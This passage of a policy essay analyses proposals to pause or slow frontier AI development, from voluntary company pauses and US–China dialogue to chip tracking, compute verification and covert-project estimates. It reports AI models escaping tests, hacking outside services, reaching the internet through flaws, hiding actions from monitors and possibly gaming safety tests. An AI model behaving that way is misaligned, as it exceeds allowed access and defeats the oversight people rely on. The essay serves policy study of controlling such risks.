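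Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that AI will make countries richer and that trade will give them more reason to cooperate. If tensions eased, states could allow a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. This would be better than permanent deterrence, but the plan lacks a test for when to begin (step 4) and does not specify who would supervise the recursion. Sharing the benefits would ease conflict (step 5), but would not settle who has final authority (step 6) or what would keep the risk low once superintelligence existed (step 7).

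Deterrence could still lead to an agreement that answers more of those questions. Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage would provide one. The inspections could then support earlier and more precise red lines. Abecassis would draw them at advanced chip manufacturing or large concentrations of compute, which are much easier to observe than automated research. But those red lines would stop advanced AI from being developed at all, so deterrence would become a way to enforce a halt. It would also have to do so before better algorithms, cheaper hardware or stronger security made sabotage ineffective. Repeated attacks might use up the best methods of sabotage and leave each side less willing to admit the other's inspectors.

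Defensive work is even easier to start (step 1), and companies, charities and governments can do it separately. AI inspectors could help enforce an agreement (step 2), and automated alignment research would be a good use of a pause (step 3). Better forecasts could inform a decision to resume (step 4), although someone would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk. Protection against pandemics and cyberattacks directly addresses part of the misuse problem (step 5), and it could keep reducing risk as long as people maintain it (step 7). Defensive work does not determine who should control superintelligence (step 6), and whoever controls it may be able to switch the defences off.

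## How a plan would begin: from voluntary pauses to a binding agreement

Governments can prepare sabotage and strengthen defences on their own, but a halt or slowdown needs someone with the authority to impose it. Planners disagree about what would make a government want to impose one and who would have to act first. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd expects political will to grow as AI becomes more powerful and probably more unpopular, and says a sudden event, such as an AI escaping, could prompt governments to act.

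Something close to that happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. Over the next four months, companies voluntarily paused some of their work and made pledges, and the US and Chinese governments opened a new dialogue on AI. None of these steps gave anyone the power to stop a developer that wanted to continue. An enforceable pause needs a rule, inspectors who can tell whether developers are following it, and a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

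### Companies acting alone or together

The easiest first move is for one company to pause on its own, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach a level of hacking ability the company had already defined as "Critical". For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller runs and evaluations.

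In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company disclosed this only on 23 October, so a competitor that wanted to match the pause could have kept waiting for three weeks after it ended.

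The pauses gave OpenAI time to improve its security, and they give regulators some idea of what to require and how many resources that would take. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. But the company chose what to stop, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

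A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This position is reasonable for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful, but it means the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is strongest.

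Companies could avoid some of this problem by pausing together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. A company that discovered a danger would then not have to pause alone, so it would have less reason to avoid looking for one. The scheme fails if one important developer stays out. In the United States, competitors that agree to hold back their products may need the government's help to avoid antitrust lawsuits.

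Pressure for coordination has come from inside the companies too. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which said that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. He found this very encouraging, because until recently the companies had basically said they would race.

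In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators with good access could eventually check whether companies were keeping to a common limit. But the two companies had promised only to admit evaluators, which is much easier than agreeing on a pace.

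The White House Accord of 29 September had a similar weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. Even a stricter pledge would be fragile without enforcement. If each of six companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping its word under pressure, the chance that all six would do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. (The 90% is invented, and real companies' decisions would affect one another. One defection could quickly lead to five more.)

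### One government regulates first

A government can bind unwilling companies. *AI 2040* leaves serious regulation until after a deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. China hawks object that the United States can't restrict its own companies until it knows China will do the same. Kokotajlo thinks they misjudge the politics, since many Americans want regulation whatever China does.

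He also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because Rodriguez and Cox report his view that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. A simple model shows how much depends on this claim. Let the American lead be L months, let u be the new American pace as a fraction of the old one, and let d be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. If both countries previously moved at the same pace, the number of months until China catches up is:

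L / [(1 − d)(1 − u)]

Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States led China by six months in 2025. If the United States had that lead and halved its pace, the time China took to catch up would depend on how much of its progress relied on American progress. It would take 12 months if none did, 24 if half did, and 60 if four-fifths did. These shares are invented, and the real share would probably fall as Chinese developers ran out of American work to copy and had to do more of their own. Regulating first could therefore give the United States anywhere from one year to a few years to negotiate.

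Kokotajlo suggests limiting the share of compute that companies use for research and development, for instance to 20%, with the other 80% going to customers. People could keep using existing AI while companies improved it more slowly. China would also have a definite rule to copy, although inspectors would need to distinguish compute used for research from compute used for serving customers.

Most proposals that the companies support are milder. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal's main requirements. Developers of the most capable models would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would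 stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

Alex Amadori of ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti directs, replied that surviving superintelligence requires global restrictions on development rather than deployment. He is right that a company could file every report on time and still build something it can't control. Reporting rules are still a useful start, because a government that doesn't know about incidents at home can't warn other governments about them or judge when it needs stronger rules. The danger is that politicians will treat the reports as the solution.

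Domestic regulation looks like the most promising first move because it can be binding without other countries' consent. It still leaves the leading country exposed if others refuse to follow.

### Washington and Beijing

Todd, like Alexander, thinks China has more incentive than the United States to accept a slowdown because China is behind. Persuading the United States would be harder. Kokotajlo sees a partial precedent in nuclear nonproliferation, where a country that was ahead restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the leading country has a stronger reason for restraint with AI, because AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to turn on the country that owns it and easier for a president to use to become a dictator at home.

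In September 2026 the United States and China added AI to their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

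It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi Jinping did discuss AI there on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But neither AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) nor EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) mentions a formal session of the dialogue.

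Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. EconoTimes found no specific mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Keeping humans involved in military decisions could help prevent an accidental war, but it wouldn't limit how capable AI becomes. Scher and colleagues sketched a sequence for their treaty in which joint declarations and secure channels come well before any limits on training.

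The incident channel might lead to a broader agreement, because both countries would have to build institutions to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably appoint technical staff. One likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The same rules and staff would also help enforce a later agreement.

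Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those rented in overseas data centres. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China threatened countermeasures and that the summit produced no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

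Kokotajlo imagines a deal as an ongoing collaboration rather than a single treaty. He compares it to US–Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when hundreds of officials from each side were in constant contact even though they still spied on each other. The comparison makes cooperation between rivals easier to imagine, but those two countries were already fighting a common enemy. In November 2026, Bessent was still describing Chinese AI as a threat that the United States should stay ahead of.

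Some current policies would also make particular plans harder. *AI 2040* would have the United States put data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize them if the deal collapsed. But Trump said after the summit that he intended to ban American companies from building data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed this with his advisers.

### A treaty with a trigger

Governments unwilling to pause AI development now might still agree to pause it later. In a 2024 article for TIME, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which should include at least the United States and China. Its members would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The public AI safety institutes of several countries would decide when that point had been reached. After signing, the most powerful countries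 would each have an interest in checking that the others complied and that nobody else built uncontrollable AI.

Such a treaty should be easier to sign than an immediate halt, because nobody has to give up anything yet. Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous can support it and expect the trigger never to be reached. Researchers could also study more capable models before the pause began. The treaty would not affect AI built for a single task, such as climate modelling, and companies could continue with more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk was low enough.

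As an example, the proposal suggests allowing a model if its risk of causing a loss of control is below 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors. One model at that limit would add about 0.2% to the risk over a century. But if companies ran 100 such models with independent risks, the total would be about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. A treaty would therefore need a limit for all AI systems together as well as for each one. Measuring such a small risk would be even harder, because engineers have decades of experience with reactors but none with superintelligence.

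The treaty also fails if the trigger comes too late. The Existential Risk Observatory warns that another breakthrough like the transformer might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. That is a good reason to sign a treaty early, but it also means AI could go from apparently safe to dangerous between two rounds of tests. Companies might train models to do well on the tests, and the American and Chinese institutes might disagree about the results. The proposal doesn't explain how they would settle this.

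A treaty that specified the trigger but left the response vague would also leave governments to negotiate the response during an emergency. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with Astra. The company had a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability and tightened its security when Astra seemed to be approaching that threshold, but it still concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework provided.

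### The case against slowing down

The US administration opposes a binding international slowdown. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that it had harmful elements that people must manage carefully. Bessent argued that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

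This is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone. If defenders need better AI than attackers have, a country that holds back its own companies may leave its hospitals and power grid exposed. The argument is much weaker against a verified agreement that also limits Chinese models. It also assumes that foreign AI is the main danger, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were American. VOA reports that Australia has since blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal.

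Other critics think strong rules are premature. TIME quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, comparing the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Rules written too early might restrict harmless systems, delay medical discoveries and miss the kind of AI that eventually proves dangerous. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distant concern, but we can't infer from them how soon superintelligence will arrive or whether the benefits of a halt now would outweigh the harms.

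Trump's objection to global rules also fits some plans better than others. In *AI 2040*, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify that it was doing so, with no single world regulator. This would still limit what American companies could do, but the US government would keep the power to write and enforce the rules for them.

### What to prepare before a crisis

Todd and Kokotajlo both want governments to prepare for a slowdown before those governments are willing to carry one out. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which is too short to design inspection equipment, recruit experts and negotiate an agreement. A government that waits for the next incident may therefore have only two quick options, a voluntary pause or an order it can't enforce.

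| Preparation | Why it should come before a crisis |
|---|---|
| Verification equipment | Engineers need time to build it and check that it resists tampering |
| A register of AI chips | Inspectors can't monitor chips whose location nobody knows |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees may be the first to see a secret project or a hidden danger |
| AI experts in government | Officials must be able to judge companies' claims without relying on the companies |
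| Agreed red lines | People get used to each new capability and may stop finding it alarming |
| Emergency plans and an off-switch | An escaped AI could spread before officials worked out how to respond |
| A draft slowdown agreement | Negotiators could start from a text instead of inventing one under pressure |

The equipment would be cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox say the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Kokotajlo thinks companies should already be setting up divisions to develop it. An off-switch would take longer, because nobody can currently track or quickly turn off all the compute an escaped AI might be using. Todd says chips that allow this are technically possible, but older chips would remain in use for years.

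Several of these preparations would be useful even to a government that never wanted a slowdown. The Trump administration already restricts which chips China can buy or rent, and a register would make those restrictions easier to enforce. Experts in government could help it respond to cyberattacks, and protected whistleblowers could tell it about security failures that companies would rather hide. An administration could therefore build much of what a binding agreement requires while opposing the agreement.

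## Enforcing a pause: chips, research and hidden projects

A draft agreement is useful only if the parties can later detect each other's violations. *AI 2040* and the MIRI treaty propose broadly similar ways to do this. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factories, find the chips that people already own, gather them at declared sites and check what the chips are being used for. Governments would also limit progress in algorithms, look for covert projects and punish violators.

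| Measure | Readiness | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Could start soon, since few factories make them | Inspectors at every plant | Smuggling, and China's own chip industry |
| Finding existing chips | Days or weeks for the largest sites, longer for small ones | Compulsory reporting and searches | Clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips |
| Gathering chips at declared sites | MIRI's draft allows 120 days | Moving chips and building space for them | Military and intelligence data centres |
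| Checking how people use chips | Inspectors could start now; automatic equipment needs a year or more | Perhaps 1–10% of the price of the hardware | Existing models doing forbidden work |
| Restricting research | Legal precedents, but no working system | Lost discoveries and less freedom to publish | Small groups with ordinary computers |
| Finding covert projects | Intelligence agencies already do similar work | Spying, and protection for informants | A small, loyal team |
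| Punishing violators | Sanctions are available now | Lost trade and some risk of war | Great powers are hard to punish |

Someone who evades one of these measures usually has to evade others too. A group that smuggles 1,000 chips still needs researchers, and one of them may reveal the project. Restrictions on research are the exception, because evading them could produce an algorithm good enough to make most of the chip controls irrelevant.

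### From the factory to a monitored site

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that most proposals start with compute because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. Chip production is even more concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

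Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, testing and assembly until it reached a declared site. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The same plants make chips for phones, but AI chips have much more high-speed memory and specialised circuits, so inspectors could tell them apart without disrupting the rest of the electronics industry. The 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or X-ray large vehicles as they left. A chip is much easier to carry out of a factory than a missile, so inspectors have to start tracking it on the production line.

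Chips are harder to follow once a dealer has them. The United States already requires exporters to trace restricted chips to their final users, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. An agreement should close some of these gaps, because Chinese officials would help stop smugglers. But this cooperation would not help if the Chinese or American government were doing the smuggling. China also has its own growing chip industry, where foreign inspectors would see only what Chinese officials allowed.

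Some plans focus on new chips because they will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden stock of chips can train the same model whether it makes up 10% or 0.1% of the world's compute.

How hard chips are to find depends mostly on how many are in one place. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to disguise. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find small clusters, governments would make owners report their chips, compare the reports with sales records, interview technicians who build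 data centres, and send police to sites where they suspected chips were hidden.

Outsiders can do part of this work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates who owns the world's AI chips from sales figures, company earnings and press reports. Its researchers also look for data centres. They estimated the capacity of a Meta site in Ohio from aerial pictures of its cooling equipment, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But public information is limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 systems and estimated that these were only 10–20% of those in existence.

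Each government would then have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site and register the chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips again. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrapped and then hide them.

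The schedule is ambitious, since some sites would need to expand first. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version that gives the largest data centres ten days and those with more than 10,000 chips another thirty. This would be easier for inspectors but would give owners of small clusters more time to hide them. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Governments may not sign otherwise, but those sites are obvious places to put a covert project.

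### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors next have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With 2025 algorithms, chips exchange much more data during training, so slow cables between them would prevent most training while letting people use existing models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

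Monitoring on a large scale has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors mainly need to know that material has stayed where it was, but inspectors of AI chips would also need to know what the chips are being used for, because a chip can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one in seconds without moving.

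Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check the work itself without revealing business or military secrets:

1. Small devices called network taps record the data travelling along a data centre's cables and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
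2. Inspectors later choose a random sample of the hashes and ask for the matching data. If the operator has altered the data, the hashes no longer match.
3. An isolated computer inside the facility reruns the sampled work and reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether a permitted model produced it.

Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each can build its own checking equipment and compare the results. The taps would also work with existing AI hardware. Naci Cankaya, who works at MIRI, wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The system would still need guards and cameras to prevent tampering.

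Random sampling keeps the cost down. If inspectors check one task in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching someone who runs 1,000 forbidden tasks and a 99.3% chance of catching someone who runs 5,000. A government that wants to keep its cheating secret can't afford to get caught even once. Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from cryptography:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

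Sampling covers only the work that the taps record, though, and tells inspectors nothing about chips they have not found.

Cankaya argues that measuring total compute, or the split between training and use, would not be enough, because the hardest violation to detect is a permitted model doing forbidden work. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so an agreement would probably need checks from the first day on whether permitted models were improving AI. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from use, because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks.

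In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Some parts exist as written designs or in the laboratory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

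Other evidence suggests that one to two years is optimistic. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, reports Amodo's own grading of 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs. Only four were active, and most of the rest had not started or were not on track. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a field short of talent, funding and coordination, where one person with the right skills can still make a noticeable difference. More money could therefore speed up the work a lot, but a government that wanted a slowdown today would have to rely on inspectors inside datacenters.

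Building security into the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable government cheating in secret, and factories would then have to produce the new chips. One suggestion in the discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, is to start by monitoring how people use models and auditing new models after training, until better methods are ready. That might be acceptable early in a slowdown, but it would be risky once models are near expert level, because an audit could find a dangerous model only after someone had trained it.

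### How better algorithms undo the limits

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, sixteen of them manage:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Sixteen chips would need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, above which a training run needs approval, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, above which the draft bans it. (Scher and colleagues get a week and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which is faster.) Either way, the chips are of little use for a large training run with today's algorithms.

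Now suppose that researchers keep finding better algorithms, so that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year. The number of years until it has fallen a hundredfold is:

ln 100 / ln g

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of 3 each year, the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the requirement falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If the factor is 6, this takes 2.6 years. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need only 10²⁴, which is within the treaty's limit, without anyone hiding a chip or breaking a rule about compute.

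Cheats would benefit as well. Sixteen chips would take about 495 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would make sense to wait for better algorithms before starting. After t years of waiting, the training itself takes 495/gᵗ years, and the total is:

t + 495/gᵗ

With threefold progress, the quickest approach is to wait about 5.7 years and then train for 11 months, finishing after 6.6 years. With sixfold progress, the total falls to 4.3 years. Both could take considerably longer in practice, because sixteen chips may lack the memory for a large model and some improvements work only at large scale. Even so, chip limits alone would probably remain effective for years rather than centuries. To offset threefold progress, the treaty would have to lower its limit from sixteen chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would soon have to check home computers.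 Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and they are certain it is undesirable.

They would restrict research instead, partly because far fewer people do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations, including former AI companies. Inspectors would also read the code for every training run that needs approval. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

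Governments have tried similar measures before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen, though the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In the 1990s, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Governments could afford a similar programme for AI researchers, since paying 5,000 people $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year.

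A ban would be weakest against a few people using ordinary computers to work on a completely different approach to AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large research projects but not necessarily small ones. They also point out that humans learn from much less data than current AI does, which suggests that far more efficient methods are possible.

### How far a covert project could get

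The most detailed public estimates of covert projects come from *AI 2040* and its supplements. In Alexander's July 2026 summary, governments find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that a government might have hidden. A participant in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more precise estimate from one of the supplements. If China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, it can obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes competent enforcement by the United States and competent cheating by China. The participant gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply, apparently from the *AI 2040* team, notes that the estimate doesn't allow for the chance that inspectors find the project later.

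At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. The MIRI draft's limit for a single training run is a hundredth of that, so this many chips would defeat a halt that relied on keeping all training small. The *AI 2040* team is less worried because it compares the covert project with the companies that would otherwise be racing. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research and development. If a leading company had 15 million, the covert project would have one-thirtieth as many.

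Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. By Kokotajlo's rough rule, ten times more compute makes research about three times faster. A covert project with 30 times less compute would therefore be about five times slower, and would need ten years to do what the leading company would have done in two. This makes the estimate plausible if the deal begins at least two years before superintelligence would have arrived. If the deal begins only six months before, the same rule gives two and a half years, so starting early may matter as much as finding the last 1% of chips.

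A hidden project would speed up if better algorithms leaked to it, but it would slow down as its chips wore out. AI chips typically last only a few years, and replacements would be hard to get.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in this scenario has less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that a government would not think it worth trying. One reader objected that China might sign the deal just to slow the United States down while also running a covert project, so it would gain even if the project failed. The objection has some merit, because a government that would lose little by cheating doesn't need good odds. Suppose a covert project has an 8% chance of winning and an 80% chance of getting caught. By Cankaya's condition, it is worth trying unless the loss from getting caught is more than a tenth of the value of winning.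 Public embarrassment would not be nearly enough to deter a government that hoped to dominate the world.

The people involved may be harder to hide than the chips. The MIRI draft would protect anyone who reported a violation, along with their family, offer them asylum abroad, and cancel any contract that required silence. If each member of a project had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it each year, a project with 500 people would have a 99.3% chance of exposure within ten years, and one with 50 people would have a 39% chance. The 0.1% is invented, and a government that threatened relatives or isolated its staff could make it much lower. Adding staff would help a covert project make progress but also make exposure more likely. AI systems that do the research would ease this tradeoff by reducing the number of people needed.

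A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection. The country would have 24 hours to let inspectors into the suspected site, and meanwhile officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The country could not remove thousands of chips unseen in that time, but it could delete files. A more serious flaw is that every challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft would be much stronger if the country under suspicion had no vote.

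### Making violations costly

Individuals would face penalties from their own governments. The draft leaves the details to national law but requires penalties severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues mention the fines and prison terms for revealing nuclear secrets, and suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. A company that refused to let inspectors examine its code and training data could lose permission for a training run. In future, the Executive Council might be able to switch off a site's chips remotely.

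Countries outside the agreement would have great difficulty buying AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. This could work well against a small country that depends on imported chips. It would work much less well against China and the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Each could survive the other's sanctions, and an attack on either might start a war. The main penalty for either country breaking the agreement is that the other would stop keeping it too. This would strongly deter a government that fears a race but only weakly deter one that expects to win it.

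### Should governments keep AI research secret?

The MIRI draft would make it illegal to publish, teach or fund banned research, whereas *AI 2040* would have companies publish nearly everything they learn. In the discussion of the scenario's release by the AI Futures Project, one participant proposed legal penalties for sharing AI research and would limit advanced knowledge of AI to researchers with security clearances. The United States and China would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times. The participant argued that science has advanced mostly because people give their discoveries away, so preventing this would slow AI more than inspecting data centres would. The scenario's supporters expect publication to slow research too, because companies have less reason to look for discoveries they can't keep to themselves.

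Publishing AI research makes a pause harder to enforce mainly because covert projects can use the published algorithms. Publication also allows outside scrutiny, and whether that justifies the risk depends on the plan. Under a halt, few people would be doing research worth publishing, so secrecy would sacrifice less scrutiny and might be easier to maintain. Under a slowdown, thousands of people in many countries would still be improving AI, so their methods would probably leak even if unpublished, and governments would lose the outside scrutiny without keeping the methods from covert projects.

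Another participant would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. This might gain 15 to 30 years without controlling what anyone could say. The calculation for sixteen chips suggests a much shorter time, but it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the historical rate. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a severe shortage should slow them down, though nobody knows by how much.

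### How much surveillance would a pause need?

Chips can be monitored much less intrusively than people. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. The MIRI draft would let officials examine training data only under supervision, with a log of what they looked at and safeguards against copying. No equivalent measure protects a researcher who has to tell foreign officials what she is working on and whose employment the government tracks for years.

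Supporters of research restrictions can reply that, without them, algorithms may keep improving until governments have to monitor everyone with a powerful computer or give up enforcement. Monitoring several thousand specialists now might prevent that. But the group would be hard to keep small. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000 and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. Each time someone outside the group made an important discovery, officials would have a reason to expand it.

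Alexander would reduce the problem by limiting how long the pause lasts. He thinks stopping all progress in chips and algorithms could require measures that look authoritarian, so the parties should finish what they need to do within a few decades. This is a reasonable argument for using the time well, but the parties can't choose how long alignment takes. A better safeguard would be to give inspectors narrow powers that expire unless legislatures renew them. Governments should also do as much as they can by monitoring chips before they start monitoring people.

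### Who decides what the evidence means?

Even good equipment will produce results that are hard to interpret. When a hash fails to match, the operator may have cheated, the checking software may have made a mistake, or a cosmic ray may have changed a bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of tasks a day, so if one honest task in a million fails the check, they will get several false alarms every day. An agreement that treats each one as a violation will soon collapse. But if inspectors get used to blaming faulty equipment, they can miss real cheating. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence.

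He proposes testing the system in advance to learn which errors are common, then agreeing on a series of steps in which the operator reveals more and more until both sides can tell a fault from a deliberate violation. He has not worked out the steps and asks for help from people who know how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons inspectors handle such cases.

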